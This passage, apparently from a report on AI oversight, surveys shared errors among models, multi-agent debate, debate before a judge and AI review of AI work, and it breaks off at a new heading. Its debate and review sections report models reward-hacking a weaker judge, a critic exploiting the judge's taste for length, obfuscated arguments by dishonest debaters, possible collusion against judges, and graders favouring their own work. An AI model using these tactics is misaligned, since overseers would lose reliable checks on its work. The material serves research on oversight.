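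About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent here, but they can give different results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, and that testing may remove individual slips but leave shared misconceptions. If so, when reviewers see only work that has already passed its tests, an unusually large share of the remaining faults will be ones they are likely to miss too.

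Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students disputed the result. They argued that the students who wrote the programs had worked too casually on too small a problem, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than the programs in the critics' own experiments, where those experiments had reported failure rates. They added that the critics could not show whether programs fail independently by counting identical faults in the code, because two quite different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA group led by David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics, later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected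 the hypothesis that they failed independently. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, contrasts software with hardware, where parts wear out independently and spares can therefore make a system much more reliable.

Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's data, and they did not conclude that it was useless. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, and a group of three failed on about 40, so voting made failures about 17 times rarer. If the programs had been independent, a group of three would have failed only about once in a million, and voting would have made failures more than 600 times rarer.

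N-version programming was expensive because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again.

### Measuring shared mistakes in language models

Two models that are each 90% accurate will usually agree because both are usually right. A useful measure of shared mistakes has to account for this, and two 2025 studies did so in different ways.

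Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result is 0 if two models agree only as often as independent ones would, and 1 if they always agree. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both will be right on 64% of questions and will choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or 1.3%, so they will agree on 65.3%. If they actually give the same answer on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so that two models with almost the same preferences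 don't count as opposites because one narrowly favoured A and the other B.

Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models on two benchmarks of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty did not explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A few models used Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, and Goel and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ.

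*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures this more simply, by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. (Elliot Kim, the first author, is not the Kim who led the comparison of agent teams described earlier.) On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

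Models made matching errors only a little more often when they shared a developer or a basic architecture. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to the rate of matching errors, and a shared architecture added about 8. On the smaller one, a shared developer added only 2 points. Accuracy had a larger effect there, and a model one standard deviation more accurate than average matched other models' errors about 5 points more often. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the two models.

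Better models can fail together less often even if their errors overlap more. Two independent models that are each wrong 40% of the time are both wrong on 16% of questions, while two that are each wrong 10% of the time, always on the same questions, are both wrong on 10%. The stronger pair is safer, but its second model adds nothing. As models improve, a company may therefore gain more from a better model than from another reviewer.

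### Later results, and the value of a second developer

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their majority choice counted as correct. The nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been expected to reach 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items, compared with a predicted 0.02% or so for independent judges.

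Kohli estimated that similar panels of people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes across three sets of items. That comparison may overstate how well people do, because the same annotators had supplied the correct answers. But the models did no better at picking the better of two responses, a test whose correct answers were more certain. They were worth 2.0 votes on that test, and their majority vote did worse than the best single model. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

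Other studies found even less independence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models, and *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) examined stock-trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The last column of the table uses the formula for the effective number of votes.

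| Study | Answers combined | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9, from different models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30, from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| The same study | 30, from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3, from different models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | 3, from different models | 0.96 | 1.03 |

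The rows are not strictly comparable, since some studies measured correlation in the size of errors and others only in whether answers were right. Forecasts and trades may also exaggerate the problem, because an unforeseeable event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face such events too, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives a typical correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3 between their errors.

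Replacing copies of one model with different models helps. In the estimation study, it lowered the correlation from 0.91 to 0.59. Choosing models from different developers adds little further benefit. Kohli found a correlation of 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. The estimation study detected no difference between models of the same family and the rest. Chen found a small difference, 0.53 against 0.46 on a mixture of subjects and 0.40 against 0.38 on harder questions.

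Chen also measured directly how often all the models in a pool fail on the same problem. The largest pool had 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were current in June 2026. All 67 gave wrong answers to the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model, fitted to the correlations between pairs of models, predicted 2.3%. Because 17 problems are a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%. In a smaller pool, all 18 models failed on the same 5 of 63 difficult programming problems.

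The format of the questions strongly affected how often every model failed on the same one. When graduate-level science questions came with a list of options, at least one model got the right answer to each question. Chen then gave models 79 of the same questions without the options, and for 10 of those, no model got the right answer. With dozens of models and only four options, at least one model will often pick the right answer by luck. Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests, so it may understate how often all reviewers will miss a fault in real work, where they have no list of possible faults to choose from.

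### Imperfect reviewers with different weaknesses

Whether a weak reviewer is worth adding depends more on which errors it misses than on how many. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes this argument about laboratory safety. Another group had tested AI models on recognising laboratory hazards and judged them unsafe to use because none passed 70% accuracy. Radpour replies that such a model would work alongside a person who also makes mistakes. If the person spots 80% of hazards and the model 70%, and their misses are independent, only 6% of hazards (0.2 × 0.3) get past both. For a tired person who spots only half, adding the model reduces missed hazards from 50% to 15%.

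People and models may miss different things, since a model does not get tired on a night shift or stop noticing a danger because it has seen it every day for months. Radpour cites clinical studies in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. That is a large gain, but smaller than the laboratory example would suggest, because the 6% figure there is an illustration that assumes complete independence. Radpour also warns that people who come to rely on the model will start repeating its mistakes. To avoid this, a laboratory could ask its staff to record the hazards they see before showing them the model's list.

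When the worker is also a model, the reviewer sees only the errors that the worker made and failed to notice. A reviewer that catches 80% of errors in general may catch far fewer of these if it runs on the same weights. The studies above measured whether models give the same wrong answers, which is not quite the same as whether one model will overlook another's mistake. A model may recognise an error it would have made itself, since checking is sometimes easier than doing. But it may also be too generous, as Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

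A weaker model can still be right where a stronger one is wrong. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. The strong models generally improved more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with those of their weak supervisor. The effect shrank but remained after they allowed for the difference in accuracy between the two models. This is encouraging for schemes in which modest agents check more capable ones, provided the two make different mistakes.

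A company's method of combining its reviewers' answers determines whether it can use the correct ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Chen found that voting among three models of unequal quality usually did worse than the best of the three, because two weaker models could outvote the strong one. When the models were of similar quality, a varied group beat repeated answers from the best single model by about 3 percentage points on one set of questions. On another set, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

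A minority can do better when it can prove its point. In the password-reset example, a reviewer who suspects that old links still work can use one twice and show the result, and it does not matter that four others approved the code. Many legal or strategic judgements cannot be tested this way, so the company has to rely on a vote or on somebody's opinion of who is right.

Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers look for ways that several parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than leaving variety to chance. A company could do something similar by planting known faults in its code and counting how many get past every reviewer. If three reviewers on different models all miss that a single-use link can be reused, an automatic test that opens each link twice would be a better remedy than a fourth model.

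Such trials can reveal a large blind spot much more easily than they can rule out a small one. If the reviewers together catch every one of 130 planted faults, the share of faults they would all miss could still be as high as 3%. Showing that this share is below one in a thousand would take several thousand planted faults, all similar to those that occur in practice. Butler and Finelli found, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no practical experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs. For commercial aircraft, that reliability means no more than about one critical failure in a billion hours of flight.

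## Does debate between AI models lead to more accurate answers?

The voters and reviewers described so far work separately. Letting them argue might help, because an agent that has missed something may see it once another agent points it out. Researchers use the word "debate" for two different methods. Multi-agent debate is a way to get better answers from a group of models by having them answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Debate before a judge is a method of oversight in which two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides between them. This should let judges supervise models more capable than themselves.

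### Revising answers after reading others

Du and colleagues introduced a widely copied form of multi-agent debate in 2023. The agents, usually copies of the same model, first answer alone. Each agent then sees the others' answers and reasoning and is asked to use them to revise its own answer. After a few rounds, the most common answer becomes the group's answer. Du and colleagues reported that this was more accurate than a simple vote without debate.

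Part of any gain from debate may come simply from asking several agents, so a fair test compares debate with a vote among agents that never communicate. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, compared several kinds of debate with methods that need less computation, using GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions about medicine, science, everyday reasoning and chess. Debate did not reliably score higher. On one set of clinical questions, the best score was 78% for a vote, 76% for a single agent and 73% for the debate method of Du and colleagues.

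The results depended heavily on settings. In one method, an "angel" agent proposed an answer and a "devil" agent opposed it. This method was the worst on medical exam questions, but it became the best when Smit and colleagues told the agents to agree 90% of the time. On arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers, more disagreement worked better. The right amount of disagreement seems to depend on how often the first answer is correct, which a company starting a new kind of work would not know.

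In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) more directly separated the effect of voting from the effect of debate. They gave seven sets of questions to groups of five copies of a small model. The table shows average accuracy for two such models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
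| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting outperformed debate even though it used less computing. Debaters answered again in every round, while voters answered only once. According to *iMAD* (2025), most debate systems use three to five times as many tokens as a single agent.

The averages overstate voting's advantage on some kinds of question. Debate's deficit with Qwen came entirely from two sets of mathematical problems. On each of the other five sets, which were all multiple-choice, two rounds of debate did at least as well as voting, and on average 1.3 percentage points better. With Llama, debate did worse than voting by about the same margin. With three GPT-4 agents, debate and voting were within two points of each other on all four sets that Choi and colleagues tried.

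They also found that some of the early gains reported for debate may have come from programs misreading correct answers. A program has to pick each agent's final answer out of a longer text. With Du and colleagues' rules for doing this, debate scored 75% on school mathematics and voting scored 67%. When agents wrote their final answers in a fixed format, debate scored 89% and voting scored 94%.

### Why talking may leave accuracy unchanged

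Choi and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect little benefit from exchanging answers. In their model, an agent's belief works like a bag of marbles, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a marble at random and putting it back. For every answer it receives, it adds a marble of the matching colour.

Suppose that each of five identical agents starts with three marbles for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then hears all five answers, including its own. On average three of them are right, so the agent ends up with six right marbles out of ten, which is still 60%. In general, if an agent has m marbles, a fraction p of them right, and hears n answers that are each right with probability p:

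expected new belief = (pm + pn) / (m + n) = p

In any one debate, the agent might hear five right answers and rise to 80%, or hear only one and fall to 40%. These changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

The group's vote can even get slightly worse. Before the exchange, a majority of these five agents is right 68% of the time. Afterwards, a majority is right only 67% of the time, because hearing the same answers moves the agents' beliefs up or down together, which makes their errors correlated.

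This argument holds only if the answers an agent hears are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. That is true of identical agents that all hear each other, but it can fail when each agent hears only its neighbours, or when some agents are better than others. Suppose one agent has 90 right marbles out of 100 and another has 5 out of 10. After they hear each other once, the first falls from 90% to 89.6%, but the second rises from 50% to 53.3%. Their average accuracy goes up because the better agent has more marbles, so each answer it hears changes its accuracy less. If the worse agent had more marbles instead, the average would go down.

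The model also assumes that agents only count answers, but an agent that can follow a proof need not treat it as one more vote. Debate will raise accuracy if agents find the reasons for right answers more persuasive than the reasons for wrong ones. Choi and colleagues imitated an extreme case by locking an agent's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, accuracy on logic questions was 68%, compared with 50% in ordinary debate. This method requires knowing the answers in advance. A practical substitute, which nudged agents towards the majority answer, raised Qwen's average accuracy to about 76%, still just below that of a plain vote.

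Agents' average accuracy stayed fairly flat from the first round of debate to the fifth, as the model predicts. But a single Qwen agent got 81% of arithmetic questions right, while the debating agents averaged 54% after one round. The model does not predict this drop, so reading other agents' work may do some harm that the model doesn't account for.

### When a correct minority gives way

A minority that is right may give in simply because it is outnumbered. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied this with panels of AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The researchers instructed each judge to believe something true or false about a scientific topic. The judges read two debaters' arguments, gave a verdict, discussed the question with each other and then gave a second verdict.

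In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time during the discussion, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges gave way. Judges who were alone in being right gave way somewhat more often than judges who were alone in being wrong (26% against 18%, a gap that may be due to chance), even though they had reported more confidence.

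In panels of seven judges running on different models, minority judges switched to the majority's verdict 11% of the time when they were right and 28% of the time when they were wrong. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%, but it didn't improve the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of the same model. The judges' false beliefs came from instructions, so they may have been harder to change than a model's ordinary mistakes. Even so, the results suggest using different models and recording each agent's verdict before any discussion.

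Most research has tested only one design. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, found that agents usually read everyone else's answers word for word and then vote, and that researchers had adopted this design by convention rather than by comparing it with others. It may not be the best one, since Bakker's coding swarms did better when each agent saw only a few others.

### Two debaters and a judge

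Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate before a judge in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable models give different answers to a question and take turns arguing, and a judge picks the winner. Developers then use the verdicts to train the models, rewarding the winner at the loser's expense. The hope is that honesty becomes the winning strategy, because lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to make a whole story hold together, and the opponent can refute it by exposing any one false step.

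*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a large change to a piece of software. One debater writes the code, and the other claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, which calls a standard library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented. A human judge can look up the version in a minute without understanding the rest of the code.

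Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. For example, to check directly whether White can force a win from a certain chess position, a judge would have to examine every possible line of play. But if two perfect players play one game from that position, White will win if and only if the claim is true, so the judge can watch that game instead and needs to know only the rules.

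According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), early work on debate assumed an AI system that can solve problems in PSPACE and a human who can solve only those in P. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains those it can solve with an amount of memory that grows in this way, however long that takes. With perfect debaters, such a human could judge any question in PSPACE correctly. In practice, debaters play imperfectly and judges make mistakes even about small claims.

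### Hidden evidence and visible evidence

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Early tests used questions about long stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges in this setting, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate still. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with weaker models judging stronger ones and seeing all the evidence. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

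*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains came more from debaters quoting the hidden story than from better checking. In the paper's own experiments, the judge saw the whole problem and a proposed answer. A critic ran on the same model as the proposer and could agree or disagree with the answer, so it never had to argue for something it considered false. The tasks were competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles.

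The table shows how the judge's performance changed when a critic joined the proposer. The score averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had done its own checking.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score | Judge checked: no critic → critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
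| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as claims to check. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what it had read. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The three successful pairs also had the most capable models, so general ability may explain part of the difference. The first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

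Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. On the programming tasks, adding a second independent advocate for the proposer did not have the same effect as adding a critic. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement changed almost nothing. A company making a one-off decision could get the benefit by asking for one critique instead of a full debate.

### Human judges and AI judges

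Carro and colleagues also tested people as judges, in experiments with 507 participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Debate corrected many false beliefs, but judges were still wrong about two times in five, compared with half the time if they had guessed.

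Combining several people's verdicts helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

AI judges gave mixed results, even when their instructions did not give them false beliefs. Reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

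People can be manipulated too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), researchers had one debater use a rhetorical strategy aimed at a known human bias, and concluded that such biases compromise debate as a safety method. They had kept only debates in which the strategy had already swayed an AI judge, so it would probably work less often in general. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that a debater who makes only true statements and whose side deserves to win can still steer the judge by choosing what to mention.

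### Using the verdicts in training

When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards, a model can learn to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is called reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic can prevent this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve difficult mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged each solution eight times. If six of the eight votes accepted it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

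Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but the stability is valuable because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

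The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs, its criticisms grew longer until it was winning on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting criticisms to 150 words, which also prevented the critic from explaining subtle errors properly. They expect debate training to end in this kind of exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

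An even weaker judge was easier to fool, but letting the solver reply to the criticism offset this. Extra rounds of debate may therefore matter more in training, where each debater learns to exploit the judge, than in the one-off verdicts Elasky and colleagues studied.

### Arguments too large to refute

An honest critic may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to say where the error is. Beth Barnes described this problem of "obfuscated arguments" in 2020, after it arose unplanned in experiments. A dishonest debater breaks a claim into many parts, one of which is false, so that neither debater can find the false part in the time available.

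For example, two debaters might argue about whether a number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. A fast test can show that a number is not prime without revealing its factors. Both debaters have run this test and know that the number is not prime, but they cannot feasibly find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor.

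The honest debater has to choose one range to dispute. If all ten are equally likely to contain the factor, the choice is right one time in ten. The dishonest debater then divides that range into ten smaller ones, and the honest debater has to guess again. After six rounds, there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the disputed range still contains the factor. The judge will almost certainly end up inspecting a small range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater will win.

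In this example the judge could just run the fast test. When the argument is about a research plan or a large piece of software, a critic may have good reason to think something is wrong but no equally compact evidence to show the judge. Refuting a lie is then harder than telling it, so honest debaters lose the advantage that Irving and colleagues expected them to have.

An earlier solution by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, called doubly-efficient debate, required debaters to write out their whole argument in steps that a human could judge. For software, this would mean documentation that answers every plausible objection in advance. That avoids the problem but gives up debate's main attraction, which is that nobody has to write or read the full argument.

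### Putting probabilities on the parts

Prover-estimator debate, the newer proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, does not require the critic to find the flaw. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities that these claims are true. It can say that one of them is probably false without saying which.
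3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The prover breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until the claims are small enough for a human to judge.

The prover earns a reward when it correctly names the direction of the estimator's error, with larger rewards for larger errors, and loses when it names the wrong direction. The error is the difference between the estimator's new and previous probabilities in the intermediate rounds, and between its estimate and the human's judgement in the last round.

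In the prime number example, the estimator can estimate that each of the ten ranges has a 90% chance of containing no factor and that exactly one range contains a factor. These estimates give no support to the prover's claim that all ten are empty. If the prover picked a range at random, challenged the 90% as too low, and the truth about that range were revealed immediately, it would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. The prover can gain on average only if it has better information than the estimator about where the factor is.

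Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, training toward the best strategies in this game leads the prover to answer correctly on nearly all questions. One assumption is that an honest prover can answer every smaller claim that comes up. Another is that its argument is stable, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small.

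Their example of a stable argument is a drug that two thirds of studies found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so ρ is 4. The argument from ten ranges is less stable, with a ρ of 10, because the conclusion could be certainly false even if each range had only a one-in-ten chance of containing the factor. With a thousand ranges, ρ would be 1,000. Mathematical proofs are often this fragile, since one false step can invalidate them.

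The estimator can defeat any false argument, but also a true argument that is unstable, because nothing in the rules distinguishes the two. The protocol would therefore reject some correct work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a form a computer can check, and use debate for claims that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Other assumptions may be hard to meet in practice. The human must judge the final small claims correctly. Each step can involve only a few smaller claims, because the bound on the estimator's work grows roughly eightfold with each one added. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one requires the correct answers, so nobody can run it. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an equally good one. The guarantee applies to average results, so individual debates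 can still end in a wrong verdict. Three additional authors found and fixed an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to later work.

### What makes the debaters disagree

Debate before a judge needs two debaters who each gain when the other loses, and no version of it helps if they cooperate against the judge. Rewards can provide the incentive to compete in training. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, the debaters received no rewards and argued only because they were instructed to. Kenton and colleagues used the same weights for both sides, so the opposition came entirely from different prompts and rewards.

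Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that rewards can counteract a model's bad behavior. When they prompted the model to behave badly, training still made it more accurate, and debate worked better than a judge alone. But a prompt is easier to override than a goal a model acquired in training.

Multi-agent debate gives agents no particular reason to disagree. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that agents competing to win produced misleading messages, while agents seeking consensus dropped useful disagreements too early. A third design, which asked agents for truthful and informative messages and rewarded neither winning nor agreement, was better at detecting errors.

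The successful experiments with judges mostly used strong debaters, so they provide little evidence that debate would help a group of only weak models. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct, and no debate among them beat its best member working alone. The best debate scored 87.0%, while its best member scored 87.8% alone. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the two pairs that gained nothing included the smallest judges, and Gemma-3-4B did much worse after reading a debate.

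A modest judge can benefit from debate, but it needs a critic that is better than it is at finding the relevant errors. A specialist with a narrow range of tasks but strong ability, such as one trained to find security flaws, could fill that role, though an agent of modest ability probably could not. Prover-estimator debate requires an even stronger checker, because its guarantee against dishonest provers assumes that the estimator can use somewhat more computing than the prover it opposes.

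## How well do AI models review one another's work?

In most AI review, which is simpler than a debate, one model reads another's finished work and either grades it or lists its faults. Such reviewers are cheap, and on some work they agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. But they often favour work produced by the same model, for reasons that researchers dispute, and many struggle to check a model more capable than themselves.

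### Grades, panels and lists of faults

In the simplest arrangement, a single model, the grader, scores an answer or picks the better of two. Researchers test the grader by comparing its verdicts with those from another source. They can run a program or look up the answer to a mathematics problem, but for summaries or medical advice they usually rely on human experts or on other models that wrote none of the answers.

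Judging an AI grader by how often it agrees with human experts has a drawback, because the grader loses marks whenever it is right and the expert is wrong. Experts also disagree among themselves. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) cites a panel of three models that agreed with clinicians on medical tasks more than the clinicians agreed with each other. The panel's verdicts were therefore close to those of a typical clinician, who can still be wrong.

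Panels became popular as a replacement for one large, expensive grader. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that a panel of smaller models did better than a single large one across six datasets, at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel was also less biased towards its members' own answers, because they came from different families (groups of related models, usually from one developer).

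A panel of models can average its members' scores, take a majority vote or require everyone to agree. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) examines the strictest rule, accepting a database query only if every member approves it, and tests the panel's decisions by running the queries. Even unanimous approval can be wrong if the members share a blind spot, so *JuryProbe* (2026) estimates when a panel's agreement is untrustworthy and checks those approvals against evidence.

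A critic returns a list of faults, which the worker uses to correct its work. One test of a critic is whether the corrected version is better than the first. False alarms also matter, because a worker that acts on one may break something that was right. The advantage of a critic over a score of three out of five is that somebody can verify each fault it reports. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the judges that benefited from a critic were the ones that checked its claims.

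### Do models favour their own work?

Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that leading models could recognise their own text and rated it more highly than other text. According to a summary in *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), the better a model recognised its own text, the more it favoured it, and further training could increase both effects. This would be a serious problem for a company whose writing and reviewing agents run on the same model.

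But some of this apparent bias may be guessing. Suppose a grader got a question wrong and must choose between its own answer and another model's correct one. If it can't tell which is right and picks at random, it will choose its own answer half the time, even though it isn't biased toward its own work.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replacing the grader's own inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They counted only the difference between the two cases as self-preference. They repeated four earlier studies with this control, making 37,448 comparisons in all. On average, the control removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The table gives some examples.

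| Grader | Task | Probability of choosing its own inferior answer | Difference from another model's inferior answer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | News summaries | 46.8% | −22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Programming | 15.3% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Programming | 25.8% | +10.3 |

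The first two rows repeat the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, and in both, the grader was more likely to choose another model's inferior summary than its own. In the other four rows, the larger model of each pair had the larger remaining bias, so better models may not solve the problem. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 models, similarly found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

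Roytburg and colleagues tested models that are now old. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested eight newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions that American doctors had asked in their work. Every model answered every question and then ranked all eight answers, which were unsigned and in random order. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank its own model gave it with the average rank from the other seven. If a model ranks its own answer fourth and the others rank it fifth on average, the bias is one place.

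All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight, including the models whose answers the others ranked among the weakest. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, the bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and did not clearly depend on the length of the conversation.

Because all the graders rank the same answer, this design controls for differences in quality but not for differences of opinion. A model that considers a certain drug the best treatment will recommend it and rank other answers higher if they do too. Ansari and colleagues compared the graders with each other and not with doctors, so a model that ranked its own answer higher than the other graders did may sometimes have been right. Still, a reviewer that shares the worker's opinions will rarely challenge them, whether or not it recognises the worker's text.

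### What the reviewer knows about the author

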